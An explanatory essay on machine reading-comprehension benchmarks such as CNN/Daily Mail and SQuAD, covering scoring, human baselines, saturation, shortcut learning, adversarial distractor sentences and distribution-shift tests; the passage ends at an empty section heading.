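# Saturated reading-comprehension benchmarks and the case for harder datasets

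## How machine reading is tested and what saturation means

Machine reading comprehension is a task in natural language processing, the field that gets computers to work with human language. Using a method that comes from school, researchers give a system a passage and a question about it, then compare its answer with one that people have accepted as correct. *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2020) traces programs of this kind back to 1977 and describes a 1999 test of 120 stories at third- to sixth-grade level, on which the first system got between 30% and 40% right.

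A reading comprehension dataset is a collection of such passages and questions with their accepted answers. It becomes a benchmark when researchers use it with a scoring rule to compare systems. Zeng and colleagues write the training part as a list of triples (*p*, *q*, *a*), for passage, question and answer, from which the system has to learn a function *f* such that *a* = *f*(*p*, *q*).

In *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive*, Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019) point out that linguists have no formal notation for everything a paragraph means, so they start from the postulate that whoever can correctly answer arbitrary questions about a text understands it. But a dataset contains only the questions somebody wrote, and a system may answer those correctly by using a shortcut, a method that would fail on other questions. For instance, if a passage mentions only one year,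 a system can answer any question that begins "What year" while ignoring the rest of the question.

### Four formats

In a fill-in-the-blank, or cloze, question, the system must restore a missing word or name. The survey *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019) notes that language teachers have long set such questions in exams. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from a news story about the BBC dropping the presenter Jeremy Clarkson: "Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, his lawyer says". The answer is Oisin Tymon.

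In the span format, the system answers a question by marking a stretch of the passage. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used this format for SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which they built from Wikipedia. In one passage, precipitation "falls under gravity", and the accepted answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

Multiple choice needs little explanation. Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *RACE*, collected English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. One exam tells how the postage stamp came about and asks who thought of it: the government, Sir Rowland Hill, Alice Brown or Tom. (It was Hill.)

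A free answer may use words that appear nowhere in the passage. Zeng and colleagues take their example from DROP, a dataset that calls for arithmetic. In the example, a painting sold for $16.3 million against a high estimate of $12 million, and the task is to calculate the difference in dollars, which is 4,300,000.

These formats overlap. Zeng and colleagues counted 57 reading tasks and found that 29 fit more than one category. Gardner and colleagues regard span questions as effectively multiple choice, with about a hundred options or fewer, and they suspect that most shortcuts arise because the system has so few possible answers to choose from.

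### Scoring an answer

For multiple choice and most cloze questions the score is accuracy, the percentage right. Spans need something more forgiving, because two people can mark slightly different stretches of text and both be correct. Rajpurkar and colleagues used two scores, and both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match gives one point if the system's answer is identical to an accepted answer and zero otherwise. F1 measures the overlap of words. Precision is the share of the system's words that also occur in the accepted answer, recall is the share of the accepted answer's words that the system produced, and

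F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the accepted answer is "the Treaty of Paris" and the system returns "Treaty of Paris 1783". Scoring ignores "the", so the accepted answer has three words, all of which appear in the system's four-word answer. Precision is 3/4, recall is 1, and F1 is 1.5/1.75, or about 0.86. Exact match is 0. If a question has several accepted answers, the system gets its highest F1 score among them, and the benchmark reports the average over all questions.

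F1 measures shared words rather than meaning, so a wrong answer can score as high as a right one. "Treaty of Versailles" would be wrong here but would still earn 0.67, because two of its three words match the correct answer. *NewsQA* (Trischler, Wang and colleagues, 2016) mentions the opposite problem. "1996" and "in 1996" are equally good answers, yet scoring one against the other gives an exact match of 0 and an F1 of 0.67. The paper prints the F1 as 0.5, but the standard formula gives 0.67.

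### Training, test questions and people

A pre-trained language model learns in two stages. Its developers first train it on a very large amount of general text, usually by having it predict hidden words or the next word, which requires no human labelling. They then fine-tune it by training it more briefly on questions and answers from one dataset, and the model adapts to their format and style. With later models, users can skip fine-tuning and put the passage and question in a prompt. This choice affects the score. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) lists an early ChatGPT, prompted without examples, at 86.8% on the yes/no reading questions of BoolQ, compared with 92.4% for the best fine-tuned system in its table and 89.0% for people. Some of the gap between the two systems presumably comes from the fine-tuned system's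 practice with the test's style of question.

Test questions normally come from the same source as the training questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues randomly split 536 Wikipedia articles into 80% for training, 10% for development (checking a system while building it) and 10% for the final test. Hermann and colleagues split their articles by date, but the test month and the training months drew on the same two news sites. Holding questions back is a good guard against memorisation. For example, the first system that Rajpurkar and colleagues built had an F1 of 91.7% on its training questions and 51.0% on the development questions. However, held-out questions are a poor guard against shortcuts, because the question writers' habits appear in every part of the split. A high score therefore shows that a system can handle more questions of the same kind. A separate experiment is needed to find out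 whether it can cope with a distribution shift, which is a change in the texts or questions between training and test.

"Human-level" performance is defined by the human baseline, the score of people who took the same test, but this measure is less exact than the term suggests. For SQuAD, at least three crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) answered each test question. Rajpurkar and colleagues treated the second answer as the human attempt and marked it against the others, which gave an F1 of 86.8% on the test questions and 90.5% on the development questions. A system could match any of the accepted answers, while the human attempt had one fewer to match. Trischler and colleagues had four English speakers answer 1,000 of the development questions, marked them in a different way, and got 80.7%. The choice of procedure alone can therefore move "human-level" by about ten points.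 Declerck and colleagues point out that the human score for BoolQ rests on only 100 questions, about 3% of the test. Reporting is also incomplete in neighbouring fields. Among 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and language, *HumanVQA* (2026) found 49 with a human baseline and only one that stated a time limit for the people.

### Three meanings of "saturated"

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when systems match the human baseline, when scores approach the ceiling, or when scores no longer distinguish the leading systems. The ceiling is the highest attainable score, which is usually below 100% because some answer keys are wrong or ambiguous. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found no agreed definition of saturation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) uses two, treating scores above 90% as saturation in its charts and then defining the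 term by the vanishing spread between models of the same period.

Saturation can mean matching the human baseline or reaching the highest score a dataset allows, and on RACE these are far apart. Crowdworkers scored 73.3%, but the ceiling is 94.5%, the share of questions that Lai and colleagues judged by hand to be unambiguous and to have a correct answer. A system at 74% would have matched the human baseline with about twenty points still to gain. By 2023 the best system had gained most of them, scoring almost 20 points above the baseline, according to Declerck and colleagues. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) shows that on SQuAD, too, the top F1 score passed the human figure in September 2018 and was still rising in 2020.

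A test can also fail to distinguish between systems that are still bad at the task. When RACE appeared, two strong neural networks scored 43.3% and 44.1% on its 4,934 test questions. If we treat their errors as independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about one percentage point, so the test could not rank them, even though it was far from solved. Akhtar and colleagues call this condition stagnation.

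A large enough test can still distinguish systems that score close to the ceiling. Hermann and colleagues' dataset has 3,198 test questions from CNN and 53,182 from the *Daily Mail*. If two systems both score around 75% to 80%, a one-point lead is within sampling error on the CNN questions but is about four standard errors on the *Daily Mail* questions.

Akhtar and colleagues, who turn the idea into a statistical index, call a benchmark "saturated" only when the top systems' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the ceiling. This usage is sensible because a benchmark exists to compare systems, and it permanently stops being useful for that only when their scores are close together with little room to rise. Matching human performance does not show how much room remains.

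### CNN/Daily Mail, an early ceiling

Scores on CNN/Daily Mail reached their ceiling within about a year. Hermann and colleagues wanted more training data than human question writers could supply, and they noticed that both news sites print bullet-point summaries beside their articles. They made cloze questions by replacing one name in a bullet point with a blank and using the article as the passage. This gave them about 380,000 training questions from CNN and 879,000 from the *Daily Mail*.

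They also wanted to stop systems from answering without reading the passage. Anyone who knows the *Daily Mail*, for example, can complete "The hi-tech bra that helps you beat breast X". So they used software to work out which expressions refer to the same person or thing, replaced those expressions with a shared code such as "ent212", and reshuffled the codes every time a system loaded the question. They wrote that performance on the resulting data "truly measures reading comprehension capability".

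In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) read 100 randomly chosen questions from the CNN development set, sorted them by what an answer required, and counted how many their own neural network got right.

| What the question required | Questions | Network correct |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the words around the blank | 13 | 13 |
| Recognising a paraphrase of one sentence | 41 | 39 |
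| Inferring the answer from a partial clue | 19 | 17 |
| Combining several sentences | 2 | 1 |
| Not answerable: the software had confused the names | 8 | 3 |
| Ambiguous, or too hard for people | 17 | 1 |

The last two rows add up to 25 questions, so they estimated that no system would get much above 75%. Their network was already at about that level, scoring 73.6% on the full CNN test and 76.6% on the *Daily Mail* test. Averaging five copies of it raised the scores to 77.6% and 79.2%. Large pre-trained language models did not yet exist, and the network's only pre-trained component was a set of word vectors. Each vector is a list of 100 numbers that represents which words a given word usually appears with in general text.

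Lucky answers to bad questions explain most of how a score can exceed the ceiling. In the table, the network got 4 of the 25 bad questions right, presumably by luck. A system that did the same and answered all 75 sound questions correctly would score 79%. The ceiling is also a rough estimate, because a sample of 100 leaves a margin of about eight points either way and Chen and colleagues did not inspect the *Daily Mail* questions. Lai and colleagues list scores of 77.9% and 80.9% for a later system, both well within this uncertainty. No system would have reached a 90% threshold for declaring saturation.

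The remaining room for improvement was mostly noise. The network missed only five of the sound questions, so a much better reader would have scored only slightly higher, and only two of the hundred questions required reading more than one sentence. By December 2016, Soricut and Ding (2016) wrote in *Building Large Machine Reading-Comprehension Datasets using Paragraph Vectors* that the dataset "has fulfilled its mission" and was headed for retirement. They gave the 75% as human-level performance, which conflates two of the meanings. Chen and colleagues had not tested any people; they had estimated how many questions had an answer that a reader could find.

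### The case for harder datasets

Soricut and Ding proposed a new dataset, which has been the usual remedy since. When Rajpurkar and colleagues introduced SQuAD, they argued that large, realistic datasets had driven whole fields forward, citing ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, as a famous example. Trischler and colleagues hoped that harder alternatives to SQuAD "could further push the development" of better systems. In 2020, the ReClor paper, which introduced a dataset of questions from graduate admission exams, again called for harder datasets.

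The case for harder datasets makes two claims. The first is that a harder dataset is better than a saturated one at separating good systems from better ones, and that it tracks their reading ability more closely. Difficulty alone cannot guarantee this, since the hardest questions in CNN/Daily Mail were the broken ones. The second, causal claim is that researchers build better systems because the harder dataset exists, and would otherwise have built them later or not at all. Either claim could be true without the other. A dataset might rank systems perfectly while all the improvement came from bigger models and more text. A poor measure can also prompt useful work. Hermann and colleagues used CNN/Daily Mail to develop neural networks that weight the parts of a passage by their relevance to the question, and Chen and colleagues reached the ceiling with a simplified version of one of these networks.

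## SQuAD 1.1 and the first human-level scores

By 2016 researchers had two kinds of reading comprehension dataset, and Rajpurkar and colleagues thought neither was good enough. The datasets with human-written questions were too small to train a neural network. CNN/Daily Mail was large enough, but software had generated its questions from news summaries. Rajpurkar and colleagues built SQuAD to collect human-written questions in bulk, and companies later cited their SQuAD scores when they first announced that a machine had beaten people at reading.

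### Writing the questions

Rajpurkar and colleagues took the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles with the highest PageRank (a score based on links between pages), picked 536 of them at random and split these into 23,215 paragraphs. Crowdworkers, paid $9 an hour, had about four minutes per paragraph to write up to five questions and highlight the answer to each. The researchers encouraged them to ask hard questions in their own words, and disabled copying and pasting on the web page. This produced 107,785 questions, about forty times as many as MCTest, an earlier dataset based on short stories written by crowdworkers.

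Because the question writers had the paragraph in front of them, many questions reword a single sentence. A reader can answer "What is the Rankine cycle sometimes called?", for example, from one sentence that uses "referred to" instead of "called". Rajpurkar and colleagues read 192 of the development questions and found that only 13.6% drew on more than one sentence, including cases where the reader only had to work out what a pronoun referred to.

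The first scores were low. On the test questions, picking a phrase at random gave an F1 of about 4%, and a program that looked for overlapping words got about 20%. The paper's best system, a logistic regression (a statistical model that adds up weighted clues), reached an F1 of 51.0%, with 40.4% exact matches, while people scored 86.8% and 77.0%. The logistic regression found the right sentence 79.3% of the time, so most of its errors came from identifying where the answer began and ended. Its score was also limited because it considered only phrases that a grammar program recognised as units, and just 77.3% of the correct answers were such phrases. Rajpurkar and colleagues expected the remaining gap with human performance to be harder to close.

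### The climb past the human score

Stanford University keeps the test questions secret and runs every submitted system on them, so its leaderboard tracks progress over time. For SQuAD 1.1, the leaderboard lists human scores of 82.3% exact match and 91.2% F1, which are higher than those in the original paper. Some entries are ensembles, which combine several copies of a model.

| Date | System | Exact match | F1 |
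|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Match-LSTM | 60.5 | 70.7 |
| February 2017 | BiDAF, ensemble | 73.7 | 81.5 |
| November 2017 | BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo, ensemble | 81.0 | 87.4 |
| 3 January 2018 | r-net+ (Microsoft), ensemble | 82.7 | 88.5 |
| 5 January 2018 | SLQA+ (Alibaba), ensemble | 82.4 | 88.6 |
| 26 September 2018 | nlnet (Microsoft), ensemble | 86.0 | 91.7 |
| 5 October 2018 | BERT (Google), ensemble | 87.4 | 93.2 |
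| May 2019 | XLNet (Google and Carnegie Mellon) | 89.9 | 95.1 |
| July 2021 | ANNA (LG) | 90.6 | 95.7 |
| | *People* | *82.3* | *91.2* |

The two January 2018 entries made the news. Microsoft described its result as a "human parity milestone", and Alizila's *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension* described a victory "in the battle of man versus machine". Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) reported that Alibaba's system had faced more than 100,000 questions, but that is the size of the whole dataset, most of which is training material. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) put the hidden test set at 9,533 questions, so Alibaba's lead over people was 13 questions and Microsoft's was 33. The fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2018) rejected the claim that computers were getting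 better than people at reading, and quoted the test's creator as saying that "even elementary school reading comprehensions are harder".

On F1, both systems were still more than 2.5 points behind people. An exact match always has an F1 of 1, so the difference between the exact-match and F1 scores comes entirely from inexact answers. People answered 17.7% of the questions inexactly, with an average F1 of 0.50 on those answers. Microsoft's system was inexact about as often, but its inexact answers averaged only 0.34. When people missed the accepted wording, they were usually closer to it, while the system was more often plainly wrong. No system passed people on F1 until September.

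### What the human figure measures

SQuAD's human baseline comes from marking one crowdworker's answer against the others, which penalises people for disagreeing about where an answer starts and stops. Rajpurkar and colleagues say most of the human errors were of this kind, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough".

A made-up case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose everyone understands a passage perfectly, but 70% of readers would highlight "gravity" and 30% "under gravity". We collect three answers, treat one as the human attempt and keep the other two as the key. A reader who chose "gravity" fails only if both of the others chose "under gravity", which happens 9% of the time. A reader who chose "under gravity" fails 49% of the time. The human exact match is then

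0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79.

A system that always answers "gravity" can match any of the three readers' answers, so it fails only if all three chose the longer phrase. It scores 97%. About two thirds of its 18-point lead over people comes from always giving the majority's answer, and the rest comes from having one more accepted answer to match, so none of the lead reflects better reading.

A model can learn such preferences from the tens of thousands of answers that crowdworkers highlighted in the training set. The people behind the human baseline had no such practice and were advised to spend 24 seconds on each question. The leaderboard is consistent with this explanation, since ANNA is 8.3 points ahead of people on exact match but only 4.5 ahead on F1.

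Declerck and colleagues also think the SQuAD procedure probably understates human ability, and they suspect that mediocre pay contributed. They point out that Deep Blue had to beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, whereas language researchers compare their systems with a vague estimate of average human performance. Systems can also learn accidental patterns shared by the training and test questions, while people who see only the test cannot. They conclude that there is no real evidence of "superhuman" reading, but that the existing data cannot show that people are better either.

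Two groups have since measured human performance differently. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, took a majority vote among three crowdworkers. Miller and colleagues, who were graduate students and postdocs, answered the questions themselves. Each first did 500 practice questions and checked their answers against the key.

| Human answers | Human F1 | First system to score higher |
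|---|---|---|
| Four English speakers, marked by another method (Trischler and colleagues) | 80.7 | January 2017 |
| One crowdworker against the others (leaderboard) | 91.2 | September 2018 |
| Majority of three crowdworkers (Jia and Liang) | 92.6 | October 2018 |
| Researchers after practice (Miller and colleagues) | 95.1 | April 2020 |

Machines overtook people in January 2017 or more than three years later, depending on the procedure used to measure human performance. The dates are approximate because the human scores, except the leaderboard's, come from samples of development questions, while the system scores come from the test set. XLNet had already matched the practised researchers in May 2019, and the system that passed them in 2020 did so by only 0.3 points. It is unclear how much of the researchers' advantage over crowdworkers came from practice and how much from being researchers.

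### How a fine-tuned model picks a span

BERT, the Google model in the table, is a good example of how a pre-trained model answers a SQuAD question. It takes the question and the passage as one sequence, with a marker between them (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). The network turns each word or piece of a word *i* into a vector *T*ᵢ, a list of 1,024 numbers in the larger version of the model. Each vector depends on the whole question and passage, so the vector for "gravity" changes if the question does.

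Fine-tuning adds two new vectors of the same length, *S* for "start" and *E* for "end". The start score of a word is the dot product *S*·*T*ᵢ, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The end score is *E*·*T*ᵢ. A formula called softmax converts the start scores into probabilities:

*P*ᵢ = exp(*S*·*T*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*S*·*T*ⱼ),

and the same formula applies to the end scores. During training, the computer adjusts the two vectors and the rest of the network to make the correct start and the correct end more probable. To answer a new question, the model gives each span from word *i* to word *j* the score *S*·*T*ᵢ + *E*·*T*ⱼ and returns the highest-scoring span in which the end does not come before the start.

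Here are invented scores for three words of the precipitation passage:

| Word | Start score | End score |
|---|---|---|
| falls | 1 | 7 |
| under | 4 | 2 |
| gravity | 6 | 5 |

The highest-scoring start is "gravity" and the highest-scoring end is "falls", but they don't form a valid span because the end comes before the start. Of the valid spans, the answer is "gravity", which scores 6 + 5 = 11, compared with 4 + 5 = 9 for "under gravity" and 1 + 7 = 8 for "falls".

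The two new vectors together have 2,048 numbers, compared with about 340 million in the pre-trained network. Fine-tuning changes all of these numbers a little, but Devlin and colleagues needed only about 30 minutes on one of Google's specialised chips to get an F1 of 91.0% on the development questions.

A model that picks the highest-scoring span always returns an answer, even if every candidate is poor. This does no harm on SQuAD 1.1, where the paragraph always contains the answer (SQuAD 2.0 later added questions that the paragraph doesn't answer). But it means a model can succeed without checking whether a phrase really answers the question, as long as it scores the right phrase above the others in the paragraph.

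### Why the scores rose so fast

In their survey *Machine Reading Comprehension*, Zhang, Zhao and Wang (2020) credit pre-trained language models with much of the rapid improvement. BERT was pre-trained on 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia to predict hidden words and judge whether one sentence followed another. It had therefore learned a good deal about synonyms and sentence structure before any training on SQuAD questions.

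In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) trained three generations of model on SQuAD and scored them on the validation (development) set. BiDAF, a network from 2016, had an F1 of 77.5%, BERT-large had 90.3%, and RoBERTa-large, a later pre-trained model, had 93.6%. BERT-large's error was less than half of BiDAF's, but the two models differ in design as well as in pre-training.

Two leaderboard entries come closer to isolating the effect of pre-training. In September 2017 the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence submitted a single model, "BiDAF + SelfAttention", with an F1 of 81.0%. In November it submitted "BiDAF + Self Attention + ELMo", which scored 85.8%. ELMo is an earlier pre-trained language model whose output serves as extra input to the reading system. If nothing else important changed, pre-training added nearly five points.

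Devlin and colleagues tested how the type of pre-training affects scores by keeping the text and the fine-tuning method the same and changing only what the model had to predict. A smaller BERT that learned to fill in hidden words from both sides scored 87.9% on the development questions, while a version that saw only the words to the left scored 77.8%. The left-only version was at an obvious disadvantage in marking answer spans, so the researchers added a layer that reads in both directions, which raised its score to 84.9%. The remaining three points are a fair estimate of what the better pre-training task contributed. The experiment did not include a version without pre-training, so it cannot measure the total effect of pre-training.

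Microsoft's nlnet passed the human F1 nine days before BERT did. Devlin and colleagues mention that the top leaderboard systems of the time had no up-to-date public descriptions, so outsiders could not tell how much pre-training contributed to their scores.

The large training set must have helped too, since the same kind of crowdworkers wrote it and the test set under the same instructions, though the evidence for this is thinner. When Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on another dataset, TriviaQA, before SQuAD, it gained only 0.1 to 0.4 points. Questions from elsewhere evidently added little once the model had SQuAD's own, but this result doesn't show how BERT would have done with a tenth of the SQuAD questions.

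The partial credit given by F1 raised scores, but it does not explain why machines passed people. In tests by Bartolo and colleagues, it added 12.0 points to BiDAF's score and 6.7 to RoBERTa's, while it added 8.9 to the human score on the leaderboard. It helped people more than it helped the best systems, which is why machines passed people on exact match almost nine months before they did on F1.

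The remaining explanation for the high scores is that models used shortcuts, such as word overlap and answer type. The longest run of words that a question shares with its passage averages three words in SQuAD, according to Bartolo and colleagues, and two in questions that people wrote to defeat RoBERTa. Answer type helps because a "when" question leaves only the dates as candidates. The logistic regression of 2016 scored 72.1% on questions with a date as the answer and 31.2% when the answer was a verb phrase, whereas people scored 93.9% and 82.4%. Both shortcuts require the question and the passage together, and Bartolo and colleagues note that models given only one of the two do poorly on SQuAD, unlike on cloze datasets.

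These figures show that shortcuts were available. Testing whether models relied on them required passages in which the shortcuts led to the wrong answer.

### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang did this by adding one sentence to the end of a SQuAD paragraph. The sentence resembled the question but did not answer it. They constructed it in four steps:

1. Software changed the meaning of the question by swapping in opposites and similar names or numbers. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
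2. It chose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
3. About 50 grammar rules combined the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each corrected the sentence, and three others threw out any version that was ungrammatical or that contradicted the true answer.

The paragraph still contains the right answer, and a careful reader has no reason to choose a different one. In the main version of the test, Jia and Liang tried up to five corrected sentences on each model and kept the one that lowered its score the most. Across sixteen published models and 1,000 development questions, the average F1 fell from 75.4% to 36.4%.

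Human scores also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%, but mainly because only the worst of five results was counted. When five groups answer the same question, one may well make a mistake, whatever the extra sentence says. A fairer comparison uses one sentence picked at random. On that measure, human scores fell 3.4 points to 89.2%, while the sixteen models fell about 29 points to an average of 46.6%.

The errors are clear evidence of the shortcuts. Jia and Liang examined the questions that each of four models had answered correctly before the sentence was added and wrongly afterwards. In 96.6% of these cases the new answer came from the added sentence, compared with 27.3% for people. When they checked 100 of one model's failures by hand, they found only one added sentence that could pass as a real answer to the question. The models were also more likely to stay correct when the question repeated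 exact wording from the original passage. Of the questions the BiDAF ensemble still got right, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the passage, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong.

In another version, the distraction was a string of ten words instead of a sentence. A program searched common words and the words of the question for a combination that would mislead a given model. The resulting strings were gibberish, but they lowered the average F1 of the four models to 6.7%. When the program used only common words, the average F1 was 46.1%.

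Training on such sentences helped mainly against similar ones. When Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on paragraphs with distracting sentences, its score on the main test rose from 34.8% to 70.4%. They then changed the test, using different fake answers and putting the distracting sentence at the start of the paragraph instead of the end. On this version the retrained model scored 39.2%, barely better than the original model's 34.3%. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

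SQuAD scores were also a poor guide to which models would do best on the main test. BiDAF's ensemble fell from 80.0% on the original questions to 34.2%, while a weaker model, Dynamic Chunk Reader, fell from 69.3% to 37.8%. The test can be criticized as artificial, since ordinary Wikipedia paragraphs seldom contain a sentence that nearly repeats the question with the wrong names. Training therefore gave the models little reason to check every word. That is a good explanation of the failure, but it also means that a high score on SQuAD did not require such checking. All sixteen models predate BERT, and the size of the drop applies only to them.

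### New questions from Wikipedia and elsewhere

Another possible explanation for the high scores is overfitting to the test set. Stanford kept the questions hidden, but teams could see their scores. If researchers submit many systems over several years and build on whatever scores best, their models may end up working well on those 9,533 questions but not on others.

To test this, Miller and colleagues repeated the process used to build SQuAD. They took 48 fresh articles from the same list of 10,000, used the text as it stood in mid-2016, and gave crowdworkers the same instructions, web page and inflation-adjusted pay. This yielded 7,938 new questions, on which they ran more than 100 leaderboard systems exactly as the teams had submitted them.

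Their reasoning splits the change in a model's error into three parts. Let *L* be the error, *S* the old test set and *D* the whole population of questions from which it comes, and let *S*′ and *D*′ be the same for the new test. Then

*L*(*S*) − *L*(*S*′) = [*L*(*S*) − *L*(*D*)] + [*L*(*D*) − *L*(*D*′)] + [*L*(*D*′) − *L*(*S*′)].

The first bracket is overfitting to the old test set, the second is the effect of a different kind of text or question, and the third is random variation in which questions were sampled, about 0.6 points in either direction. The new Wikipedia questions come from the same source and the same procedure as the old ones, so the second bracket should be close to zero. A large drop in scores on the new questions would therefore have to come from overfitting.

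Scores on the old test and the new questions differed by only 1.5 points on average, and 95% of the models were within 2.7. The two sets of scores lie almost perfectly on a straight line, which suggests that overfitting did not drive the progress. If it had, the most recent models would have lost the most, and scores on the new questions would have levelled off while those on the old test kept rising.

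The better models lost slightly more on the new questions. One version of BiDAF lost 0.7 points, while XLNet lost 2.7. The new questions are probably a little harder, or their answer keys a little noisier. Mild overfitting is a less likely explanation because the practised researchers also lost 2.7 points, from 95.1% to 92.4%, and nobody had tuned them to the test.

Miller and colleagues also compared scores on the public development questions with scores on the hidden test. These agreed too, except for three systems that scored suspiciously high on the development questions, which their developers had used to train them.

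So the progress on SQuAD carried over to new questions of the same kind. This isn't evidence that the models avoided shortcuts, however, since shortcuts would work on the new questions too. Miller and colleagues then changed the source of the text and kept the rest of the procedure, collecting about 10,000 questions each on *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products.

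| New test set | Average model fall in F1 | BERT's fall | Human fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | about 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | about 11.5 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 11.9 | 3.0 |

Pre-training on Wikipedia can't have inflated BERT's SQuAD score much. The pre-training data included English Wikipedia, very likely with the articles behind SQuAD, but BERT's score fell about as little on questions about *New York Times* articles as on the new Wikipedia questions.

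The drops on Reddit and Amazon are harder to explain. The questions cannot be much more difficult, because human scores fell by only about three points. Miller and colleagues checked whether the new sets had different answer types, had larger grammatical differences between question and passage, or required harder reasoning. Reddit and Amazon questions did require world knowledge more often, but each of these differences explained at most a small part of the drops.

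Unlike in Jia and Liang's experiment, a better SQuAD score predicted a better score on the new texts. Each additional point on SQuAD corresponded to about 1.4 additional points on Amazon reviews, so the gap shrank as models improved. Training on more datasets improved robustness less reliably. Delphi, a model trained on six of them, beat every SQuAD-only model on Reddit and Amazon, but many others with similar training were hardly more robust. XLNet and the practised researchers had tied at the top of SQuAD with 95.1%, but the tie did not hold on the new texts. On Amazon reviews, the researchers scored 92.1% and XLNet 81.7%.

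## Experiments that remove part of the text

Jia and Liang looked for shortcuts by adding a sentence to the passage, but other researchers remove text. In these partial-input tests, a model has to answer without the passage, the question or some of the words. If it still answers correctly, answering did not require the missing text.

*Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this. Let *x* be a question with its passage, *y* the accepted answer, *f* a model, and σ an operation that deletes the information a particular skill needs. Shuffling the words, for instance, deletes most of the grammar. If *f*(*x*) = *y* and *f*(σ(*x*)) = *y*, then *x* is solvable without that skill. A single model is enough to establish this, because it proves there is at least one way to answer without the skill.

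A failure proves much less, because if one model gets *x* right and σ(*x*) wrong, another might still get both right. If the model gets *x* wrong, we learn nothing about that question, so the method suits datasets on which models already score well. Any one correct answer may also be a lucky guess, so researchers compare scores over a whole dataset with the score for guessing.

Some researchers train a new model on the reduced text, which measures how much the remaining text reveals about the answers. Others use a model trained on the full text and remove words only at test time. The test input is then unlike the model's training data, so its score probably understates how much the remaining text reveals.

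### Hiding the question or the passage

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) ran the test on five datasets: CNN, SQuAD, the Children's Book Test, Who-did-What and bAbI. In the Children's Book Test, the passage is 20 consecutive sentences of a story, and the question is the 21st with one word missing and ten candidates to fill the gap. In Who-did-What, the passage is a news article, and the question is the first sentence of another article about the same event, with a person's name removed. bAbI consists of 20 simple tasks that a program generated from templates.

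Kaushik and Lipton hid the question by giving each passage a random question instead. They hid the passage by replacing it with gibberish that contained the candidate answers in random places. The table shows the results for their stronger networks, with F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Full text | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
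| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

On the Children's Book Test, where guessing would score 10%, a network can often fill the gap from the sentence around it. On Who-did-What, a network that never saw the real question still chose the right person more than half the time. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that it had memorised facts about particular people. They rate CNN as the most carefully designed of the cloze datasets, perhaps because Hermann and colleagues had replaced the names with codes. That rating is generous, since a network given only the passage still got half its full-text score, with an average of 26 names to choose from.

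Some of Kaushik and Lipton's other results are harder to interpret because the network was weak even with the full text. On one bAbI task it got 60% without the question and 39% with it, which suggests that training had gone wrong. They also report that the last story sentence is about as useful as all 20. For missing names, though, the network in that experiment scored 22.8% with one sentence and 22.6% with twenty, while their stronger network reached 74.9%. The weak network may have been unable to use the rest of the story.

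Models needed both the question and the passage to reach high scores on SQuAD. The question-only score of 4.0% matches what Rajpurkar and colleagues got by picking phrases at random, and Kaushik and Lipton call the dataset "unusually carefully-designed". Sugawara and colleagues found that removing the question cut the F1 of BERT-large, a later model, from 91.5% to 12.0%.

The way researchers hide the text can greatly change the result. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) report question-only scores of up to 98.5% on SQuAD 2.0, the later version with some unanswerable questions. They had inserted the accepted answer into an unrelated passage, so a model probably only had to find the phrase that didn't belong. Kaushik and Lipton's gibberish passages mixed the answers to several questions with random words,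 and none of the answers stood out in this way.

A low partial-input score also doesn't prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, using natural language inference, a task in which a system decides whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. They added a code letter to each sentence. A in the premise with B in the hypothesis meant "follows", A with F meant "contradicts", A with D meant "neither", and so on for other letters. A single letter doesn't reveal the answer, so a model that sees only one sentence can do no better than chance. A model that sees both can get every item right by learning nine pairs of letters. Feng and colleagues mention that this caution applies to the favourable verdict on SQuAD.

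### Shortcuts that use both question and passage

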